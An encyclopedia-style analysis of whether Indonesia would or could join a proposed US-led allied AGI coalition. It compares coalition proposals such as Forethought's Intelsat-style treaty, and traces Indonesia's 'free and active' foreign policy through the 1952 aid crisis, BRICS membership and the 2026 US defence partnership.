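# Indonesia as a prospective member of an allied AGI coalition

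## The proposed coalition and the choice before Indonesia

An allied AGI coalition is a proposed group of states, led by the United States, that would jointly develop or control the most advanced artificial intelligence and share its benefits. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some writers define it more strictly, including Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. Its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) counts only systems that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who do it now, including experts.

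No allied AGI coalition exists. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) compared one well-known set of predictions with events up to May 2026 and found no coordinated coalition of democracies. The closest existing body is Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that coordinates supply chains for AI and chips.

Indonesia is one of the largest democracies outside the American alliance system and belongs to no other military alliance. It is on none of the membership lists described below, and there is no public sign that any government has approached Jakarta about a joint AGI project. *Beyond the Superpowers*, a 2026 opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, instead places Indonesia in an Asian AI grouping with India and Vietnam that would stay out of both the American and the Chinese camp. Whether Indonesia would join an allied project is therefore hypothetical, and the best evidence comes from comparable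 offers that Jakarta has accepted, refused or tried to renegotiate.

### Membership rules in the proposals

The early proposals are now mostly of historical interest, though later writers borrowed much from them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI anywhere in the world. Its signatories would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and divide the benefits equitably among themselves. A country that declined to sign would therefore be subject to the moratorium and have no claim on the benefits. The paper explicitly left political feasibility aside.

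In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which proposes a coalition with two circles of members. The first, a tight alliance of democracies, would build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Aschenbrenner wanted Britain in it for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other core democracies for their industry. His model was the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons. The second circle, open to non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise that the builders would not use superintelligence offensively against its members. In return, those members would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on applications with military uses.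 Aschenbrenner proposed no voting rule for either circle.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case that October in "Machines of Loving Grace", calling the strategy an "entente". *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes an informal coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in AI by scaling up quickly, controlling the supply chain and denying authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then offer the benefits to a widening group of countries in exchange for their support of its strategy for promoting democracy. A government that avoids taking sides would find this political condition harder to meet than a technical one. The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the strategy as contrary to American security interests, arguing that nobody yet knows how to control the AI the entente would be racing to build.

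Forethought's proposal is the most detailed. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global network of communications satellites from the 1960s onward. The January 2026 note turns this model into a draft treaty, which it describes as unfinished and probably wrong in its specifics. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Any other country, including China, could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules.

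In Forethought's scheme, countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52 percent, and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 10 percent goes to all countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies and individuals get no vote. Most questions need a simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone. Major questions, such as which values to train into the system or whether to release a model, need two thirds of the vote and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

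With about 3.5 percent of the world's people, Indonesia would receive only roughly 0.2 percent of the project's equity from the reserved pool. A seat on the board of governors requires contributing more than 1 percent of the investment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so 1 percent of a project that size would be $10 billion, and the note calls for runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The seat would not give Indonesia a veto, because the founders' shares of 52 and 15 percent total 67 percent, enough to pass even a major decision among themselves.

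Indonesia would give up less by staying out than one might expect. A non-member keeps its good standing if it commits no aggression against members and doesn't train any model using more than 10²⁷ computational operations in total without permission. In return, it gets a share of the profits, paid access to some models, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. No Indonesian developer works anywhere near the training threshold, so the pledge would barely restrict Indonesia today. The larger loss would be in hardware, because Forethought lists the right to buy frontier chips, meaning Nvidia's H100 (a 2022 design) or better, among the benefits for members only.

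*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes a loose network of democracies instead of a treaty. Members would build, deploy and govern the technology together, with no formal structure and hence no votes. A country's influence would depend on the fast permits, land, clean power, capital and technical skill it contributes. Members would gain investment and tax revenue from data centres on their soil, and perhaps preferential treatment under American export controls on advanced chips. Speed matters most in the paper's financial model. A year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled, so a country hoping to earn its place as a host would have to compete on speed. The model covers ten countries, including India and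 the United Arab Emirates but not Indonesia.

Two other recent plans would change Indonesia's choice. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized "bridge powers" build frontier AI without the United States or China. Participation would range from founding member to research partner, with access scaled to contributions. The paper defines a bridge power by its existing research talent, data and computing infrastructure, and on that test Indonesia looks more like a research partner than a founder. Forethought treats such a project partly as leverage, because other democracies could threaten to build it to get better terms from Washington. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, relies instead on decisive action by the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. If they did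 this, there might be no allied coalition for Indonesia to join.

### Why a coalition might want Indonesia, and why it might not

Forethought concedes that its list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine countries have about 760 million people, some 9 percent of humanity. Indonesia would increase their combined population by more than a third and be the first member from the developing world. Wider representation would make the coalition more legitimate, which matters in practice if the project becomes as powerful as its designers expect. In another note in the series, Forethought argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, and that countries outside it should therefore receive major benefits and credible reassurance.

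Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that middle powers left out of the coalition will make their own arrangements with Beijing or form blocs among themselves. They add that data centres in the Persian Gulf states, Washington's current favoured partners, cannot serve Asian users who need fast responses. Indonesia has land and people close to those users, and minerals that the supply chain needs. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and Manning list geopolitical advantage among the usual motives for sharing AI's benefits abroad, along with development and the technological self-determination of poorer countries.

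The first argument against admitting Indonesia is secrecy. Each additional government with access to a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, gives spies another place to steal them from. Forethought chose the Five Eyes partly because they already have arrangements for handling secrets together. Small groups also agree faster. Another objection is that Indonesia has close ties to America's rivals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on the Gulf states, in part because of their ties to the Chinese government. A sceptic in Washington could raise a similar concern about Indonesia, which belongs to BRICS, the grouping of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

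*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the AI body that China initiated, describes a trade-off between cohesion and breadth. A club of like-minded states is more cohesive but has fewer members, while a body open to all has to settle for thin common rules. An AGI coalition needs cohesion to guard its secrets and breadth to keep outsiders from racing against it, which is why many of the designs have an inner and an outer circle. Most of the reasons for wanting Indonesia are reasons to share benefits with it, and most of the objections concern secrets and votes. An American planner working from these proposals would therefore probably put Indonesia in the outer circle, which Jakarta might not accept.

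### Indonesia in brief

Indonesia is an archipelago of about 285 million people, with the world's fourth-largest population and its largest Muslim population. The country belongs to the G20 and has the largest economy in Southeast Asia, at roughly $1.4 trillion a year, but income per head is only around $5,000. The government aims for Indonesia to become a developed country by 2045, the centenary of independence, and officials see AI as one way to get there. In August 2025, according to Reuters' *Indonesia eyes 'sovereign AI fund' to drive development, document shows* (2025), the authorities in charge of AI policy proposed a state fund to help make the country a regional AI hub.

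Indonesia is a presidential republic. Authoritarian rule under Suharto ended in 1998, and since 2004 voters have elected the president directly, for at most two five-year terms. Freedom House, an American monitoring group, rates the country "partly free", which could matter to a coalition that admits countries because they are democracies. President Prabowo Subianto, a former general and defence minister, took office in October 2024. The constitution requires the president to get the legislature's consent for international agreements that have far-reaching effects on the public and burden the state's finances, or that require changes in the law. Full membership in an AGI project would almost certainly meet that test.

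Prabowo's government has moved quickly to join international organisations. Indonesia became a full member of BRICS in January 2025, less than three months after he took office (Fortune, 2025). It is also seeking to join the OECD, the Paris-based club of mostly rich market economies. Abel Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, calls Jakarta's choice of AI rules one of the most visible tests of that bid. Indonesia also belongs to MIKTA, an informal group with Mexico, South Korea, Turkey and Australia. A country report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) presents MIKTA as a way to diversify beyond Washington and Beijing, but says it has a modest record and little to offer on hard security.

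### Hedging and the four options

Scholars of international relations call this pattern hedging. A state that hedges keeps useful ties with rival powers at once, so that no single choice is decisive. Much of the term's current meaning comes from the Malaysian political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee, who developed it in work on how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. For Kuik, a state hedges when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain, by pursuing policies that deliberately counteract one another. Some aim to profit from good relations with a great power, for instance through trade and regular diplomacy. Others insure against those relations going bad, through quiet military modernisation or by drawing in other powers. Hedging differs from balancing, in which a state arms or allies itself against a threat, and from bandwagoning, in which it sides with the stronger power.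 Indonesians have an older term for their own version, the "free and active" foreign policy, and an analyst quoted by the news agency ANTARA used it to explain why Indonesia became a founding member of China's AI body.

A country that hedges, as Indonesia does, can join many organisations as long as none requires it to leave the others, but an AGI coalition might. Forethought's proposal would exclude countries that are not in good standing from all AI-related trade, so if China kept training frontier models on its own, membership would require Indonesia to stop buying Chinese AI. Indonesia has four options, which differ mainly in how much they would let it keep hedging.

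A full member would invest in the project, vote in it, have complete access to what it produces, and accept all the project's duties on security, trade and AI development elsewhere.

An associate member would have some of the benefits and duties without full access or a full vote. Aschenbrenner's outer circle and the research-partner level that Abecassis and colleagues describe both come close to this.

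Indonesia could also make separate bilateral deals with the United States and anyone else who offers good terms, trading minerals, data-centre sites or market access for chips and models. It would remain free to deal with China except where a contract prevented it. But it would have no seat in the coalition, and a foreign government whose permission it relied on for access could withdraw that permission overnight. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts how, in June 2026, a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls.

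Indonesia's last option is to stay outside with no special agreement and rely on the open market, freely downloadable models and Chinese suppliers. Under Forethought's rules, an outsider that behaved well would still get cheap, restricted access to models and its 0.2 percent, but the looser network that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose guarantees an outsider nothing.

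## Free and active foreign policy, from the 1952 aid crisis to the 2026 defence partnership

Indonesian governments justify nearly all their foreign policy by a rule they call "free and active" (*bebas aktif*). "Free" means that Indonesia does not side with a power bloc, and "active" means that it still takes part in world affairs. Whether the rule would keep Indonesia out of an allied AGI coalition depends on what it prohibits, which Indonesians have disputed since the 1940s. On a strict reading, Indonesia may not join any bloc, while on a looser one it must refuse military alliances and foreign bases but may sign binding economic and technical agreements with any partner.

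### Hatta and the two reefs

The rule goes back to a speech that Mohammad Hatta, then vice-president and prime minister, gave on 2 September 1948 to the committee that served as Indonesia's provisional parliament. The republic was still fighting the Netherlands for its independence, and an opposition led by the Communist Party wanted it to side with the Soviet Union. Hatta argued that Indonesia did not have to choose between Russia and America. He said it should decide its position by its own interests and refuse to become the object of other countries' conflict. Indonesians remember the speech as "rowing between two reefs" (*mendayung antara dua karang*).

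Five years later Hatta (1953), in *Indonesia's Foreign Policy*, explained the idea to American readers in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He ruled out joining either bloc and rejected a third bloc meant to counterbalance them. He disliked the word "neutral" because in international law it means impartiality between states at war, and a member of the United Nations may have to act against an aggressor. He conceded that Indonesia would in practice have to be neutral if war broke out. Indonesia would accept help from any country, provided it did not reduce Indonesia's independence.

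Hatta's reasons were mostly practical. Indonesia had too many islands to defend by force, so it was safer to give nobody a reason to attack. Taking sides would also have inflamed politics at home while the government was still putting down rebellions. Because the prices of exports such as rubber swung sharply, he did not want Indonesia's economy tied to a few other countries' economies.

Hatta also quoted a 1952 definition by Wilopo, then prime minister, which is the closest the early texts come to a legal test. Indonesia would decide case by case, without pledging itself permanently to either bloc or pledging to stay out of every dispute between them. Legislators kept this idea in Law 37 of 1999 on foreign relations. The law's official explanation distinguishes free and active policy from neutrality and defines it as the freedom to take a position on each international problem without binding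 the country in advance ("a priori") to one world power. That definition does not mention bases or alliances. An explicit ban on military pacts appears elsewhere, for example in *Indonesia's Foreign Policy/The Principles of the Foreign Policy* (2016), a summary of the doctrine that draws on state guidelines from 1993.

The texts don't settle the matter, since a strict reader can quote Hatta against third blocs and a looser one can quote him in favour of foreign aid. The political scientist Herbert Feith, who worked in Indonesia's information ministry in the 1950s, saw similar disagreement among the politicians around him. He writes in *The Wilopo Cabinet, 1952-1953* (1958) that nobody opposed the policy in public, but that communists took it to mean opposing imperialism, while people who wanted to move closer to Washington argued that an independent policy was simply one that took Indonesia's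 own needs seriously. It is more useful to look at what happened when a government signed an agreement.

### The aid agreement that ended a cabinet

In 1951 the US Congress reorganised foreign aid around defence through the Mutual Security Act. A country that wanted only economic and technical aid could sign under Section 511b, which required a vague promise to promote goodwill and world security and to take agreed steps to reduce international tension. A country that also wanted military aid had to accept the six conditions of Section 511a. It had to make similar promises about goodwill and tension, honour any existing military obligations under treaties with the United States, build up its own defences and use the aid effectively. The condition that caused most of the trouble required it to contribute fully, within its means, to its own defence and to "the defensive strength of the free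 world".

Indonesia's foreign minister, Achmad Subardjo, accepted Section 511a in a note to the American ambassador, Merle Cochran, on 5 January 1952. The note had the force of an international agreement. Subardjo seems to have obtained two small changes to the conditions, but the one about the free world stayed as it was. He did not take the matter to the cabinet, although there was time for a meeting before Cochran's deadline of 8 January. Prime Minister Sukiman knew about it and President Sukarno probably did, but the defence minister and the army command did not.

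The news reached the papers on 5 February, and the cabinet discussed it for the first time three days later. Ministers told Subardjo to get the condition removed, or at least the words about the free world. If that failed, he was to get Washington to accept Indonesia's interpretation of the phrase. While they waited for a reply, the cabinet's support collapsed. On 12 February Masjumi, the large Muslim party to which Sukiman belonged, refused to take responsibility for the agreement. Two days later parliament passed a motion that all treaties required its ratification, and on 16 February the other main coalition party, the nationalist PNI, called on the cabinet to step down.

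On 19 February the State Department refused to delete the condition, but agreed to read it as referring to "free and sovereign countries" and to let the Indonesian government decide what it could contribute. The concession came too late. Subardjo resigned on the 21st and the whole cabinet on the 23rd, two days before it would have had to explain itself in a parliamentary debate. The sum at stake was $8 million, according to TIME's *On the Fence*.

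This is the closest precedent for Indonesians punishing a government for signing alignment terms, but it is not a clear-cut one. Sukiman's coalition was already weak. Feith lists deadlocks over the peace treaty with Japan, regional councils, relations with the Dutch and the budget. He also suspects that army leaders, who had been quarrelling with the cabinet for months, helped to push it out. Cochran himself called the agreement a "pretext" in a May 1952 telegram that the U.S. State Department later published. Some critics objected more to the secrecy than to the terms. One small coalition party said it objected to Subardjo's procedure, not to the government's foreign policy in general.

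Even Hatta, who formulated the free and active doctrine, may have been willing to live with the terms. According to *The Ambassador in Indonesia (Cochran) to the Department of State*, an aide to Sukarno told Cochran in April that both the president and Hatta wanted the new government to honour Subardjo's assurances. The claim is second-hand, and the aide was telling Cochran something he badly wanted to hear.

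Still, the terms themselves mattered. In October 1950 an earlier government had turned down American military aid that would have required it to disclose the size, equipment and plans of its armed forces. On 22 January 1952, two weeks before the story broke, Cochran asked for a guarantee that Indonesia would control its exports to the Soviet bloc, which even the Sukiman cabinet did not give him.

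Wilopo, who succeeded Sukiman, proposed in September 1952 to replace the agreement. In October the U.S. State Department, in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Indonesia*, still preferred to keep Indonesia under Section 511a, provided that Jakarta genuinely accepted the implications. Instead, on 12 January 1953, the two governments concluded a new agreement on economic and technical cooperation, and another on some undelivered equipment for Indonesia's police. The new foreign minister assured Cochran that he had cleared the drafts with cabinet members and PNI leaders. Within a year, Indonesia was accepting American aid again, including a little equipment, without the pledge to the free world or the secrecy. Because both changed at once, nobody can say for certain which had mattered more.

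### SEATO, Bandung, Suharto and AUKUS

Indonesia found it easier to reject a formal alliance. In September 1954 the United States, Britain, France and five other countries founded the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), a defence pact against communism, and Indonesia refused to join. The following April it hosted a conference of 29 Asian and African governments at Bandung. Several, including Pakistan, Turkey and the Philippines, were American allies, so the final communiqué was a compromise. The governments accepted every nation's right to collective defence but opposed using it to serve the particular interests of a big power. Indonesia helped found the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961.

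Indonesia has kept the doctrine since then, but has at times leaned heavily to one side. In 1965 Sukarno proclaimed an axis with Beijing, Hanoi, Phnom Penh and Pyongyang. Suharto, who pushed him aside soon afterwards, leaned towards the West for three decades. *Between Two Reefs*, a survey of Indonesian strategic thinking by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes his government as nominally neutral in the Cold War but openly anti-communist, and eager for American investment. A group of mostly Western creditor governments met every year to agree on aid to Indonesia, and Suharto bought American arms. But he signed no defence treaty with Washington and hosted no American base. When Indonesia and four neighbours founded the regional association ASEAN in 1967, they declared that all foreign bases in the region were temporary.

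Suharto's record is good evidence for the looser reading, with the large qualification that he had no free parliament to answer to. He also moved closer to an alliance in December 1995, when he signed a security agreement with Australia that the two governments had negotiated in secret. They promised to consult each other about threats to either country and to consider a joint response. Indonesia cancelled the agreement in September 1999, when Australia led the international force into East Timor.

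Indonesia also objects to alliances it has not been asked to join. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Indonesia's foreign ministry said it was deeply concerned about a regional arms race and reminded Australia of its duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Prabowo, then defence minister, was milder, saying that November that he understood and respected Australia's reasons. Indonesia would probably complain about an AGI coalition with military aims whether or not it was invited to join.

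### The 2026 defence partnership

With Prabowo as president, the defence ministry has had more freedom to act. On 13 April 2026 his defence minister, Sjafrie Sjamsoeddin, and the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a partnership at the Pentagon. The U.S. Department of War's very short *Joint Statement on Establishment of the U.S.-Indonesia Major Defense Cooperation Partnership* (2026) covers military modernisation, training and education, and exercises and operational cooperation. The two countries will "explore" developing new weapons together, including undersea and autonomous systems, and will cooperate on maintenance and repair. They also committed to more joint training of special forces.

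The statement does not promise mutual defence or grant bases or the right to fly over Indonesian territory, and it specifies no weapons, dates or sums of money. In a June 2026 paper for RSIS, a research school in Singapore, Iis Gindarsah calls the partnership a framework for building capability and not an alignment pact. In Gindarsah's account, the United States wants partners to look after their own waters so that American forces can concentrate on China. Indonesia wants cheap patrol craft and drones because Chinese vessels keep entering the North Natuna Sea, where it claims the resources.

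Gindarsah's doubts about the partnership would apply equally to an AI project. Indonesian firms can build hulls and airframes but are weak in sensors, propulsion and the software that makes a drone autonomous. Indonesia will stay dependent on American companies if they offer only licensed assembly, but American export rules would have to permit each transfer of design knowledge. Gindarsah also thinks that Prabowo has room to cooperate only because the partnership doesn't look like coalition-building, and that the political damage would be much greater if it did.

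A test of this came in the week of the signing. On 12 April an Indian newspaper reported on a draft agreement that would give American military aircraft "blanket" permission to cross Indonesian airspace for contingencies, crisis response and agreed exercises. According to The Strategist's *Indonesia shouldn’t give blanket airspace access to the US* (2026), which opposed the deal, aircraft would be able to cross on notification alone until a further notice ended the arrangement.

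Indonesia's foreign ministry had been trying to slow the draft down for some time. *Indonesia’s foreign ministry urges caution over U.S. military overflight proposal* (Teresia and Widianto, 2026) describes a confidential letter that the ministry sent to the defence ministry in early April. The diplomats wrote that the deal would give "the impression that Indonesia is involved in an alliance" and make the country a potential target in a regional war, and that it could damage relations with China. They added that American military aircraft on surveillance missions had violated Indonesian waters and airspace 18 times between January 2024 and April 2025, and that Washington had never properly answered Jakarta's protests.

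Two Indonesian sources told Teresia and Widianto that the ministers had been due to sign the overflight deal at the Pentagon on 13 April, but the joint statement did not mention it. The defence ministry then told the state broadcaster, RRI, that the request was separate from the partnership (*Indonesia Clarifies U.S. Overflight Request Not Part of Defense Pact*, 2026), and elsewhere described the document as a draft under review. On 15 April a foreign ministry spokesperson said that Indonesia had no policy of unrestricted airspace access for anyone, and cited the free and active policy by name (RRI, *Foreign Ministry*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the letter stopped the signing. An American official pointed out that the ministers could have discussed the matter in private.

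The disagreement between the ministries goes beyond bureaucratic rivalry. CSIS cites a survey in which more than 70 percent of Indonesia's defence community regarded China as a military threat in the South China Sea, and a smaller majority wanted to work more closely with outside powers such as the United States. But polls of the general public and the wider elite show a strong preference for staying neutral between Washington and Beijing. An American negotiator who talks mainly to the defence ministry could overestimate Indonesian support for closer ties with the United States.

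Lawyers have a more specific objection to blanket overflight. An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, starts from the Hague Convention of 1907, which forbids states at war to move troops or supplies across neutral territory. If Indonesia let American military aircraft use its airspace during a war between the United States and China, it would come close to a classic breach of neutrality. Hatta expected Indonesia to be neutral in any such war, so he would presumably have objected too.

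The partnership survived the row. In June, Sjafrie said Indonesia was working on a proposal from Hegseth to turn Kertajati airport in West Java into a repair hub for Hercules transport planes, which set off another argument (CNA, *Proposed US Hercules repair hub in West Java sparks debate*, 2026). The annual exercise with the United States and its allies opened as usual on 31 August (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia, US and allies launch annual military drill*, 2026). But the partnership has little substance so far, and that August Santoro still called it a "paper pact" (*The five pillars to transmute Indonesia-US defense partnership*, 2026).

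### Which coalition terms would break the rule

Indonesia does not treat every close tie to a bloc as forbidden, as the strict reading of its free and active policy would require. It took American aid a year after the 1952 crisis, let Western creditors finance Suharto's development plans, joined BRICS and now plans to build drones with the Pentagon.

The looser reading fits much better but needs a correction, because Section 511a would have given the United States neither an alliance nor a base and still helped bring down a cabinet. Indonesians seem to object to promising in advance to add to one side's strength, or to treat that side's rivals as their own. Economic and technical agreements are acceptable unless they contain such a promise. Roughly the same distinction appears in what Wilopo wrote and in the 1999 law.

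The doctrine gives opponents of a deal inside the government a respectable way to object, as the diplomats did in April, and such objections can delay the deal or remove its worst clause. I think there is still some truth in the sceptical view that the doctrine constrains nobody. If every faction can claim it, then interests and domestic politics decide, and politicians describe the decision in its language afterwards. Suharto's 1995 agreement with Australia is the best example.

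Excluding China would be the hardest term for Jakarta to accept. Forethought's rule against AI trade with countries not in good standing closely resembles the export guarantee Cochran asked for in January 1952. It would also make Indonesia dependent on a few economies, which Hatta wanted to avoid. Amodei's entente has a similar problem even without a trade ban, because backing its democracy strategy is close to contributing to the strength of the free world.

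The 2026 partnership already provides for joint work on autonomous weapons, so military use of AI is less of an obstacle than obligations or the use of Indonesian territory. Indonesia could probably buy or co-develop a military AI system for its own patrols. But a data centre in Indonesia that ran American military operations would be more like the overflight deal, because an enemy of the United States might treat it as a target.

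Indonesia has little reason to object if coalition members keep model weights secret, just as arms makers guard their designs, but it has more reason to object if the coalition's terms are secret. Hatta wrote in 1953 that a government could hardly conclude a treaty without parliament's knowledge, and in 2026 a leaked draft caused a public row within days. The Quebec Agreement, which Aschenbrenner uses as a model, would be a poor one to follow here because Roosevelt and Churchill kept it from their own legislatures.

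Legislators cannot dismiss a president over a policy, so parliament could not bring down Prabowo as it helped to bring down Sukiman. Legislators could refuse to ratify the agreement, or a later president could cancel it, as Indonesia did with its Australian treaty in 1999. For an AGI coalition, a late withdrawal might be worse than a refusal to ratify, because the departing member would already have seen some of the coalition's secrets.

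## Joining BRICS in January 2025

Indonesia became a full member of BRICS on 6 January 2025. Many people in Washington see BRICS as the kind of bloc Hatta ruled out, a third one meant to counterbalance the other two. Indonesia's membership raises the question of whether a government that has joined a group with China and Russia can still join an AGI coalition led by the United States.

### From Johannesburg to Kazan

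Indonesia could have joined more than a year earlier. In August 2023 the leaders of the five members at the time (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) met in Johannesburg to choose new ones. According to bne IntelliNews' *Indonesia says not now to BRICS membership offer*, South Africa's negotiator, Anil Sooklal, said that Indonesia had asked the others at the last minute to leave it off the list. Indonesia was chairing ASEAN that year and wanted to consult its neighbours first. In the Cabinet Secretariat's *Press Statement of President of the Republic of Indonesia* (2023), President Joko Widodo (Jokowi) was vaguer, telling a journalist that Indonesia had not sent the required letter of interest, did not want to rush, and already had excellent relations with all five members.

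Others in Jakarta shared his caution. Yose Rizal Damuri, who ran the think tank CSIS Indonesia, said in the Jakarta Post's *Indonesia may need to tread lightly with BRICS interest* (2023) that nobody would have argued about membership five years earlier. But with Russia at war in Ukraine and China in a trade dispute with the United States, he thought joining might alienate Indonesia's other economic partners. The Conversation's *Jokowi is right not to join BRICS for now* argued that anti-Western feeling within the group conflicted with Indonesia's free and active policy.

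Existing members kept inviting Indonesia to join. In the Jakarta Post's *BRICS hopes to see Jakarta join, RI ambassadors say* (2024), Indonesia's ambassador to India said Delhi hoped Indonesia would join because it saw the country as an Indo-Pacific power.

On 24 October 2024, four days after Prabowo took office, his foreign minister, Sugiono, announced at the BRICS summit in Kazan, Russia, that Indonesia would seek full membership. The Diplomat (2024) called the bid Prabowo's first major foreign policy initiative. Sugiono said that joining expressed the free and active policy and did not mean entering a camp. VOI's *Indonesia Conveys Desire To Join BRICS* lists his domestic reasons as food and energy security, reducing poverty and improving the workforce.

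The rest of the accession process was quick. The Johannesburg summit had already approved Indonesia's membership, and the members were only waiting for a new government in Jakarta to confirm its interest, according to BRICS Brasil's *Brazil announces Indonesia as full member of BRICS* (2025).

The offer had changed very little between the two decisions. If anything, BRICS had become harder to present as neutral because Iran had since joined. The main change was that Prabowo had become president. Yohanes Sulaiman (2024), in *Indonesia and BRICS*, notes that Prabowo had said in a campaign debate that Indonesia could lead the Global South, and argues that he wanted more leverage in negotiations with the West. Sulaiman also interprets Prabowo's decision to stay home with his new cabinet during the Kazan summit as a signal to Washington that nothing fundamental would change. That interpretation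 is speculative, and Prabowo did attend the next summit, in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025.

Jokowi's supporters cited Indonesia's free and active foreign policy as a reason to stay out of BRICS, while Sugiono cited it as a reason to join. The policy could probably be used to justify either answer to an invitation to join an AGI coalition, so the decision would depend heavily on who was president at the time.

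### What membership requires

BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its members have no duty to defend one another. A new member needs the approval of all the others, but Sulaiman notes that it need not meet any standards on trade, finance, governance or the environment, or follow any binding agreement. The group is loose enough that sources disagree about how many members it has. Brazil's official notice counted eleven, including Saudi Arabia, which had accepted its invitation only ambiguously. Six months later, VOV World (2025) counted ten.

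BRICS makes decisions by consensus, a principle its *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) reaffirms, so the other members cannot outvote Indonesia or commit it to a policy it opposes. If China or Russia wanted a summit declaration to condemn an American-led AI project, Indonesia could block that sentence. Consensus also limits what the group can do. In May 2026 the foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi ended with a chair's statement, which governments commonly use when they cannot agree on a joint text.

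The New Development Bank, which the five original members founded to finance infrastructure and sustainable development, has firmer rules. It is a separate institution with its own treaty, and countries must buy shares to join. Prabowo said in March 2025 that Indonesia would do so. The treaty guarantees the five founders at least 55 percent of the votes together and caps each later member at 7 percent. Forethought's scheme for an AGI project reserves control for its founders in much the same way. If Indonesia accepts a small vote in a Shanghai-based bank, it could hardly object in principle to a small vote in an AGI project, although access to AGI matters much more than a bank loan.

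At Rio, BRICS leaders also issued a separate statement on AI governance, warning that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence. Indonesians who oppose joining an AGI coalition of nine rich countries could quote that warning. Supporters could reply that Indonesia's entry would make the technology less concentrated, especially if Indonesia received a real share of the benefits.

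Other parts of the statement would be more awkward for a coalition. The leaders want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and say countries must avoid duplicate initiatives "at all costs". They encourage open-source development and call for cooperation to give all countries access to AI technology and its "critical components". An allied project that kept its model weights secret and restricted chip exports would do roughly the opposite.

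But the text creates no legal duties. The leaders call it a set of guidelines, limit it to non-military uses and leave each country to apply it through its own laws or through international frameworks. They add that cooperation on open source should follow national policies and priorities. They promise only to "seek" a common position and to coordinate in other forums. That September, foreign ministers said in a joint media statement (BRICS, 2025) that they would implement the leaders' statement. Within a year China had set up its own AI organisation outside the UN, with Indonesia among the founders, which suggests that neither government read the warning about duplication strictly.

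The New Delhi Declaration, which BRICS leaders adopted on 12 September 2026, is weaker on AGI than its predecessor. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions only that the leaders see "immense opportunities" in AI for growth and development. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the Indian commentator Mithun MK (2026) describes commitments on access, safety, digital skills and international cooperation, but no restraint on the development of the most advanced models. He considers this a missed opportunity at a time when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves asking for a slower pace.

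At the same summit, according to Mithun MK, Xi Jinping proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and large language models. China chairs the group in 2027, which will give him a chance to turn the proposal into a programme. The proposal could matter more to Indonesia than the declarations, because if Beijing gives BRICS members good models they can download and run themselves, paid and restricted access to an allied project's models will look less attractive, unless the allied models are far better.

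### Trump's tariff threat

The United States reacted with public tariff threats, which had little effect on Indonesia. On 6 July 2025, while the leaders were meeting in Rio, President Trump announced on social media an extra 10 percent tariff on any country "aligning themselves with the Anti-American policies of BRICS" and wrote that there would be no exceptions. He had earlier threatened the members with 100 percent tariffs if they created a currency to replace the dollar.

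The next day Trump sent Prabowo a letter setting a 32 percent tariff on Indonesian goods. He had announced the same rate in April, before the threat, so it included no surcharge for BRICS. About a week later the two presidents agreed on 19 percent, and Indonesia did not have to leave BRICS in return. That deal became the basis for the 2026 trade agreement.

Brazil and India, both founding members of BRICS, did worse that summer. Trump raised tariffs on many of their goods to 50 percent, but his stated reasons were Brazil's prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and India's purchases of Russian oil. BRICS membership may have made him more willing to punish both countries. Still, Indonesia's treatment shows that a member could get better terms by offering Washington something it wanted.

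The threat shows that an American president can treat BRICS membership as hostile whenever it suits him, which makes it riskier to rely on Washington's permission for access to AI models.

### The OECD application

While declining to join BRICS, Jokowi's government sought to join the OECD, whose members opened accession talks with Indonesia in February 2024. Prabowo kept the OECD application going after Indonesia joined BRICS. A BRICS member can also seek OECD membership, as Brazil is doing.

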